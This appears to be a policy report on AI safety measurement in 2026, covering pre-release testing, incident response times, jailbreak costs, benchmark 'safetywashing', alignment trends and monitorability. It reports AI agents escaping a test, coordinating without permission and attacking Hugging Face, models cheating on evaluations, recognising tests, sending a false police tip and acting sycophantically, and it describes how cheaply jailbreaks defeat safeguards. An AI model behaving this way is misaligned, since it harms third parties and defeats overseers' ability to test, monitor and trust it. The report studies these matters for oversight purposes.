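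Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to an official cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request affected Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on September 22. News of the request broke on September 24. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

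A pre-release test takes about two weeks, so a 17-day interruption can cover the whole period in which a test would have happened. Coverage of that month's releases also depends on the tester. METR tested at least two of the four models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) before release, while AISI apparently tested none. AISI can still test models after release, as any customer can, but by then users are already exposed to any problems it finds.

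The American government has wider access but discloses less about it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the government's testing center had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. That is good coverage of American frontier developers. But the government still hasn't published its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what share of models it has tested or by what standard.

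The American review also leaves out open-weight models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Anyone can test such a model once its developer publishes it, and in July AISI and the American center jointly assessed the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3. But testing before release matters most for these models because their developers can't recall them.

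### Testers inside the company

Tests run shortly before release also come too late for dangers that arise during development. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, a tester with only API access can't see whether the company monitors all the copies of the model its staff use.

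Apollo proposes that outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this because it wants to do such work itself, but its argument about timing holds regardless. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture.

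The main question at OpenAI is now how much outsiders can see. The company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Counting companies with embedded evaluators would not distinguish this arrangement from employee-level access. A better measure would record which models, logs and staff the evaluators can reach, and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

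### How coverage can rise while knowledge falls

A test is useful only if it detects the problem it is looking for. In a simple case:

share of dangerous models found = share of models tested × share of dangerous models the test detects

Suppose testers examine half of all frontier models with a test that detects 80% of the dangerous ones it is used on. They find 40% of all dangerous models. A year later they examine every model, but the test now detects only 30% of the dangerous ones. Coverage has doubled, but the share of dangerous models they find has fallen from 40% to 30%.

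A test is saturated when the newest models pass nearly all of it. If three successive models score 97%, 98% and 98%, the test can no longer show how much they differ or what they can't do. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, most of the benchmarks Anthropic used to estimate the model's general capability were too easy for it. Saturation can also make outside testers more dependent on the company they are testing. When METR's hardest software tasks failed to set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 can do, METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. It therefore relied partly on evidence from Anthropic to judge that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress.

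Harder questions help only if the model gets enough computing power to attempt them. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable AI agents appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they solved and how fast the most advanced AI seemed to improve. A tester who sets a low limit could record a model as tested and harmless when an attacker using more computing power would get it to do much more.

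Many tests also measure only a weak proxy for the risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a study in which people without expertise tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.) But when 153 people tried to do multistage work in a real laboratory, AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many finished.

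A test of written protocols would therefore have made the models look more dangerous than the laboratory trial did. But the trial doesn't prove the models were safe, because a study of 153 people can miss a modest effect, especially if few people in either group finish. Its result also may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so testers will keep using written questions for most new models. CSIS recommends that testers state which harm they are testing for, who might cause it, and which obstacle the model would remove. A table that only marked biological risk as "tested" would leave out these details, as well as the type of test and its limits.

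Cheating makes test scores an even less reliable proxy for what a model can do. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skills. If a model gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test, its score may be weak evidence that it could carry out the attack. Testers can discover cheating by reading the record of what the model did, but that takes far longer than adding up scores.

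Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Mythos 5.2 recognized it was being tested in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. This gap differs from low coverage, and running more of the same tests won't close it. Researchers would have to check which tests had predicted what happened after release.

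Developers' risk assessments already reflect some of this uncertainty. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had tested no less than before, but it had learned that earlier results deserved less confidence, which is useful to know even though it makes the company less sure that its models are safe.

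AISI has begun to address the methods as well as the number of tests. On October 1 it described security changes to its own evaluations of dangerous capabilities and the work that remained. On October 12, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, it set out the new challenges facing developers and the technical practices they most urgently need to meet them. One could measure coverage by the share of these practices a company follows, instead of by how many models it has tested, and revise the list as models change.

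## How quickly are AI incidents found, reported and fixed?

Some failures get past every test, so it matters how quickly someone notices and stops them. Six events mark the stages from failure to repair. Onset is when the harmful behavior starts, detection is when someone responsible for the system recognizes it as a problem, and containment is when the behavior stops. The developer may then notify the authorities and tell the public, often on different dates. Lasting repair is when the cause is gone and there is good reason to think the failure won't return.

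The order in which incidents are found, reported and fixed can vary. Users often notice a chatbot's failure before its developer does, and a victim may announce an attack before the company responsible knows about it.

### Incident counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID), an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Until 2022, it had recorded fewer than 100 a year. The OECD's incident monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure, and its six-month average was then 326 a month.

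The OECD can count more incidents in a month than AIID does in a year because the two collect cases differently. AIID's human editors check each submission against a set threshold of AI involvement. This gives cleaner records, but it is slow and favors English-language news and famous cases. The OECD uses software to find incidents in news reports in many languages. This catches more cases, but the total depends heavily on what journalists cover.

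Both counts could rise even if AI systems were becoming safer, because more people use them and more reporters write about them. But the true increase may also be larger than 55%, because AIID's editors keep adding cases to earlier years and have had more time to do so for 2024 than for 2025.

Dividing incidents by use would help, but neither database records how much AI is used. The number of ChatGPT users can serve as a rough substitute. Sam Altman said ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025.

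| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in AIID | 233 | 362 | +55% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 300 million | 800 million | +167% |
| Incidents per million weekly users | 0.78 | 0.45 | −42% |

The lower rate isn't good evidence that AI became safer, because many of the incidents have nothing to do with ChatGPT. In one of Stanford HAI's examples, scammers used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans that they were in a relationship with him, and the victims didn't have to use AI at all. Users also differ in how much risk they create, since someone who runs AI agents all day gives them far more chances to go wrong than someone who asks for a recipe. Hours of agent work would be a better denominator for agent failures, but developers don't publish comparable figures.

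The scam also shows why many recorded incidents are hard to time. It had many perpetrators and victims, so it had no single starting point, and no developer could have contained it by changing one model.

### How companies rate their own response

Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders how well their organizations had responded to AI incidents. From 2024 to 2025, the share answering "excellent" fell from 28% to 18% and the share answering "good" fell from 39% to 24%, while "needs improvement" rose from 13% to 21%.

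Only 8% of organizations reported any incidents in either year, so few could judge their response from experience. The rounded percentages are consistent with 7 of 38 organizations answering "excellent" in 2025 and 18 of 64 in 2024, though some larger groups would also fit. If the groups were that small, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the drop from 28% to 18% about a quarter of the time.

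Combining the top two ratings gives stronger evidence. The share answering "excellent" or "good" fell from 67% to 42%, a drop that would happen by chance only about one time in eighty. Something probably changed, but it may have been the incidents rather than the response. Among organizations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Managers may also have raised their standards. Respondents gave opinions of the response, so the survey can't show whether anyone took longer to act.

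### Legal deadlines

Laws on AI incidents set deadlines for only one of the six moments, when the authorities are notified. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's code of practice sets deadlines in days. The table compares these rules with an older US scheme, run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for reporting crashes of vehicles with automated driving.

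| Rule | Time allowed after the company learns of the incident |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (once those duties apply) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
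| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours |
| NHTSA crash reporting, as amended in 2025 | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for others |

The deadlines for reporting AI incidents are broadly as strict as the one for crashes, but the rules differ more in what companies have to report. A crash is reportable to NHTSA only if the automated system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. A company can check this from the vehicle's records, without deciding whether the system was to blame. Under the AI laws, companies must judge whether an event was serious enough to report and whether the model caused it.

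In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law defines critical safety incidents in terms of death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt. Because the hack fell below the threshold, cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to one would have made no difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and that those did not trigger the law either.

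Every deadline in the table also starts when the company learns of an incident, so a company that takes months to notice one can still report it on time. This gives companies a slight incentive not to look for incidents. NHTSA's scheme has the same weakness, but a crash usually leaves a damaged car, a police report and witnesses, while an AI agent's mistake may leave no evidence outside the developer's own logs.

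Outsiders can study crash reports because NHTSA publishes them. California runs a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law (text on Counsel Stack). The state will publish anonymized, aggregated summaries each year from 2027, but these may not include the dates needed to calculate delays.

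Companies can also leave details out of their incident reports. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise reported the crash but omitted the dragging, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million a year later. Regulators caught the omission because they could compare the report with video of the crash. They would need an AI agent's logs to check a report on an AI incident in the same way.

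### Four cases

Four of the best-documented incidents are from 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X. The two incidents from 2026 are the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip about a homicide that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

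| | ChatGPT | Grok | Hugging Face attack | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | April 25, 2025 | July 7, 2025, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | July 11, 2026 | July 2026, day unknown |
| Detection | April 27 | July 8, morning | Hugging Face: by July 16, day unknown. OpenAI: July 19 | Late September, day unknown |
| Containment | April 29 | July 8, afternoon | Hugging Face: by July 16, day unknown. OpenAI: July 20 to 29 | Unknown |
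| Notice to authorities | Unknown | Unknown | Hugging Face: by July 16, day unknown. OpenAI, to the EU: unknown | Early October, day unknown |
| Public disclosure | April 27 | July 8 | Hugging Face: July 16. OpenAI: July 21 | By October 9 |
| Lasting repair | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The two chatbot failures were short because millions of people could see them. OpenAI says it concluded within two days that the update had gone wrong, changed the model's instructions that night and finished restoring the previous version on April 29. The lag from onset to containment was four days. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, so if those remarks count as detection, OpenAI detected the problem before onset. It released the update anyway because its other tests looked good.

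xAI said its faulty update was active for 16 hours. Stanford HAI describes an update that relaxed Grok's safety filters, while xAI blamed outdated code that made the chatbot echo users' posts. The explanation matters for timing the repair, because removing old code takes an afternoon but a decision to make a chatbot more provocative may cause trouble again. In May 2025, less than two months earlier, xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring after Grok posted unprompted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Fast containment of one failure evidently didn't prevent the next.

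### Five starting points for the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is the most fully documented AI incident so far. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises between July 29 and August 16 and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, starting on July 8, roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on July 11.

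The length of the attack depends on what counts as part of it. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six days, which matches the period of unauthorized communication that METR studied, July 8 to 13. METR says the attack itself began on July 11 and wound down on July 12, while OpenAI dates the last intrusions to July 13.

METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the dates of detection and containment come from the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert on July 19 led to the discovery. That is eight days after the attack began, but the same agents' behavior had been giving warning signs for much longer:

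| Possible starting point | Date in 2026 | Days until the July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves the first message for other agents | May 12 | 68 |
| An OpenAI team sees unauthorized messages and internet access | About May 26 | 54 |
| A security tool raises an alert about agent activity | June 27 | 22 |
| A second alert follows an outage | July 5 | 14 |
| The attack on Hugging Face begins | July 11 | 8 |

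OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before July 19. On June 27, responders traced the alert to agents in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. After the July 5 alert, the company took the affected system offline, repaired it, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders handling that response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, though another team had noticed the messages in May. Much of the delay occurred because people didn't connect the warnings and act on them, so a faster alarm alone might not have shortened it.

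The two companies then investigated the attack separately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face therefore took at most five days to detect the attack and shut it down. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking about its own data. KQED reported that OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on July 20, days after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own.

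OpenAI took between one and ten days after the July 19 alert to contain the incident, depending on what counts as containment. It soon stopped the tests that were running, reported that it had shut down most work with that family of models by July 23, and found and shut down one more version on July 29. OpenAI has since set a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Outsiders could check whether staff meet that limit if OpenAI published the response times.

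### The false police tip

Detection took much longer in the Philadelphia case. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model sent the tip in July and that Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so even a 24-hour reporting deadline would have shortened it by two weeks at most.

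### Evidence on response times

Existing research does little to show whether such delays are typical. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) reviewed 130 studies of AI governance and accepted average detection and response times as relevant outcomes. It calls the field "procedurally mature but scientifically immature" because most studies record whether an organization followed a process, such as holding committee meetings, and few test whether the process reduced harm.

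The review is weak evidence about incident response in particular because it excluded studies of purely after-the-fact measures, which would contain much of that evidence. It also gives conflicting numbers of search results, 589 in one place and 4,286 in another.

### The planned American reporting system

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design a way for them to do so. Within days, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government.

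The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company, so it would cover the Hugging Face attack, which fell below California's threshold. The agencies also ask companies to report near-misses, keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what the agents did. These records could supply the dates when incidents began, which are missing from most public accounts.

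*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, November 30, 2026) points out that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Hoefer adds that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Companies therefore have a reason to leave out the dates that would show how long they took to respond.

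## Are safeguards and monitoring improving as fast as capabilities?

Papers, budgets and tests are only useful if they make AI systems harder to misuse and easier to supervise. The results so far are mixed. The best-defended models became much harder to misuse in 2025, but others remained easy to misuse. Alignment has improved on some tests and worsened on others. AI agents seem to be getting harder to monitor.

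### What it costs to defeat safeguards

Developers protect models against misuse by training them to refuse harmful requests and by running separate programs that screen questions and answers. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests to the same model. Testers can measure how strong safeguards are by how much time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

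The best-known figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI's experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. They needed 10 minutes to succeed with the earlier system and over 7 hours with the later one, about forty times as long.

Steady growth at that rate would mean that the time needed doubled about every five weeks. In the same report, AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubled about every eight months. These rates don't show that safeguards improved seven times as fast as capabilities. Two systems are too few to establish a trend. The 10 minutes also exclude the work of discovering the weakness, which was already public, whereas AISI's experts had to develop a new attack themselves for the later system. Both measures are in hours, but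 an hour of an attacker's time has no fixed relation to an hour-long hacking task.

Seven hours is also less than a day's work for an expert, though AISI expects a novice to need far longer. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Progress was much slower outside biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. Open-weight models took very little time to break, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove most safeguards. The 40-fold increase therefore describes the best-defended systems in one subject, and AISI warns that progress can look rapid or slight depending on what one measures.

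Later figures don't extend the series. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours in May 2026 to get hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT. That is slightly less than the seven hours for biology, but AISI had often found safeguards on other subjects easier to break. Six hours for hacking might therefore even be an improvement, but no earlier time has been published for the same subject and developer.

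*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares developers by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for their models. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every subject tested and $24 for hacking alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with these attacks would cost more than $14,000.

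The cost figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are lower bounds because FAR.AI stopped searching before it succeeded. The most expensive model to break therefore costs at least 240 times as much as the cheapest. All four figures assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Attackers can choose the weakest model that meets their needs, so an average over models is misleading:

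price of a dangerous ability = lowest cost of breaking any model that has it

Suppose four models can all help with a certain attack, and their safeguards cost $14,000, $14,000, $300 and $58 to break. The average is about $7,100, but an attacker can choose the cheapest and pay $58. If the developers of the two best-defended models double the cost of breaking their safeguards, the average rises to about $14,100 and the attacker still pays $58. Their work helps only while no weakly defended model has the same ability, and that is most likely to be true just after a new ability appears.

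According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found already has a known defense, and other developers were using those defenses. If so, much of the delay is in adopting safeguards rather than inventing them. FAR.AI has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes a minimum standard based on such defenses. But AISI also found that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

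Expert time may soon stop being a good measure of how hard a safeguard is to break. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Once software does most of the searching for jailbreaks, money is a better measure than hours, but the cost of an attack will also fall as computing gets cheaper. So a safeguard that costs as much to break as it did two years earlier may have improved.

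### Safety scores that rise with capability

Models do not seem to become harder to misuse automatically as they become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. Differences in GPQA score accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

Many other safety tests do track capability closely. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this for a wide range of tests in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

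They recorded the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's value on this combination is its capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results, so it summarizes them fairly well.

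Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They used the Spearman correlation, which for rankings without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly opposite ones give −100%.

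| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY, used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| Recognizing everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
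| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four safety benchmarks in the table therefore ranked the models much as another capability test would. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem.

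A benchmark of this kind can't show whether safety is keeping pace with capability. A model's safety score can be written as:

S = a + bC + r

C is its capability score, a and b describe the line that best fits all the models, and r is how far the model lies above or below that line. If r is always close to zero, S rises whenever C does. A chart of the two would then show safety keeping pace even if nobody worked on safety, because both scores measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a new model scores 80 on truthfulness, up from 60 for the previous one, and the line predicts 78 for a model of its capability. Only the two points above the prediction could be evidence of safety work.

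Such a score can also rise while the danger increases. Greater knowledge helps a model avoid misconceptions, but also helps it answer questions about weapons, as the strong negative correlation for WMDP shows.

The improvements are still real, and a user who gets fewer false answers is better off whatever the cause. A correlation across models also doesn't prove that capability alone produced the improvements, because companies that can afford to train stronger models may also spend more on making them safe. This explanation is less likely for TruthfulQA, because Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 69.7% even among base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as chat assistants.

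Small changes in how a test is scored can matter as much as what it tests. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common calibration measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as answers become more accurate, so a model can improve its score without getting better at judging how likely it is to be right.

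The study tested an older generation of models, with Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B among the most capable, and the correlations may have changed since, as they had before. ANLI, a set of language questions chosen to fool the best models of its time, probably once measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. AISI later found, as the study did, that greater capability brings little or no extra protection against jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, so that readers can see how much of a rising score reflects more than greater capability.

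### Are models becoming better aligned?

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also does alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026) that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for what people now entrust to them. The graphs illustrate his intuitions and contain no data.

The argument is easier to test in the form of a product:

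expected harm = number of actions × chance of failure × harm per failure

Suppose a developer cuts a model's rate of misbehavior from 1 in 1,000 actions to 1 in 4,000. Over the same period, the model takes ten times as many actions, and each failure does twice as much damage because the model controls more important systems. Expected harm rises fivefold (10 × 2 / 4), although each action is only a quarter as likely to fail. Alignment researchers usually report only the failure rate. Developers publish little about the number of actions, and estimates of the harm per failure are mostly guesswork, so nobody can yet check Barak's conclusion with real figures.

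Barak disagrees with the idea that present models are already aligned well enough to take over alignment research and close the gap themselves. In Barak's view, alignment needs many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and groups of agents, not one clever idea. AI can help with these experiments, as it already does with well-defined failures, but companies will keep giving models increasingly important work in the meantime.

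Some later evidence also counts against the claim that more capable models are better aligned. In September 2026 AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on the software or services that a target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack. These findings concern one kind of misbehavior in hacking tests, where models may act differently than in ordinary work. Alignment may still be improving on average, but the findings show that it doesn't improve on every measure with every new model.

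Progress in alignment also depends on whether training in one situation changes behavior in others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that some training does. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

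Seven months later, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that certain kinds of training can generalize, because Lindsey was describing how training often turns out. Neither source gives results across several generations of models, so they can't show whether generalization is getting better or worse.

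A safety score can mislead when the test resembles the model's training. Suppose new training cuts a model's misbehavior from 40% to 5% on dilemmas like those it trained on, but only from 40% to 35% in an unrelated audit. Only a seventh of the improvement carried over (5 percentage points out of 35). A developer that published only the first result would seem to be making rapid progress. Publishing both results for each new model would show whether alignment training is becoming more general, which matters more for safety than a high score on a familiar test.

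### Monitoring AI agents

Developers can't guarantee that an agent is aligned, so they also monitor what it does. They commonly use another AI model to review its actions, its written reasoning or both, and to block harmful steps. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from an AI system's actions and reasoning when it does something wrong.

Barak thought the best news about AI safety in early 2026 was that models showed little sign of scheming or colluding with one another. People can no longer supervise models reliably by themselves, but this meant developers could use some models to monitor others. Barak added that this needed constant checking.

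*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of frontier models before release, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This is the clearest decline in any of the series on safeguards, alignment or monitoring. It is also more convincing than a trend found in retrospect, because AISI published its expectation in May and then tracked these properties. The decline doesn't show how many more harmful actions now go unnoticed. Barak's hope that models won't collude could still prove right, but the decline makes his best news less secure than it was in March.

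### How long before open-weight models catch up?

Much of this protection disappears once an open-weight model reaches the same capability, because users can remove its safeguards and no developer can monitor its use. The delay before open-weight models match closed ones is therefore time to prepare, for example by using closed models to repair software.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts this delay at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as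 Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published three months later, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well on Epoch's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), the newest comparison, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulations. The delay was four months if measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro's release in October, or five if measured to November, when Moonshot published its weights. The November date is the right one to use for preparation, because Moonshot could still have changed or withdrawn the model before then.

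| Estimate | Test | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | Several | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | New simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

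AISI's range differs from Epoch AI's partly because AISI's four-month figure comes from short tasks and its seven-month figure from long attacks, while Epoch AI combines its results into a single index. The seven-month figure closely agrees with Epoch AI's range.

The comparisons also fall on either side of a jump in capability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. In July, AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from before this jump and warned that its result didn't predict how soon open-weight models would reproduce the jump. Six to seven months before Epoch AI's October estimate was March or April, around the time of the jump. The longer delay may therefore reflect faster progress in closed models rather than a slowdown among open-weight developers. Nearly every row uses different models and tests, so the table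 supports a shorter delay than in 2025 but no clear trend within 2026.

Open-weight models often lag less in general capability than in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In its 2025 trends report, AISI measured a lag of four months on a popular set of benchmarks but as much as eight on METR's time horizon. AISI suggested that developers of open-weight models may concentrate on well-known benchmarks, or that their models may struggle more with long tasks. The lag was about seven months on Epoch AI's test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos, which few developers are likely to train for. Anyone planning defenses should therefore use a lag measured on the dangerous ability itself.

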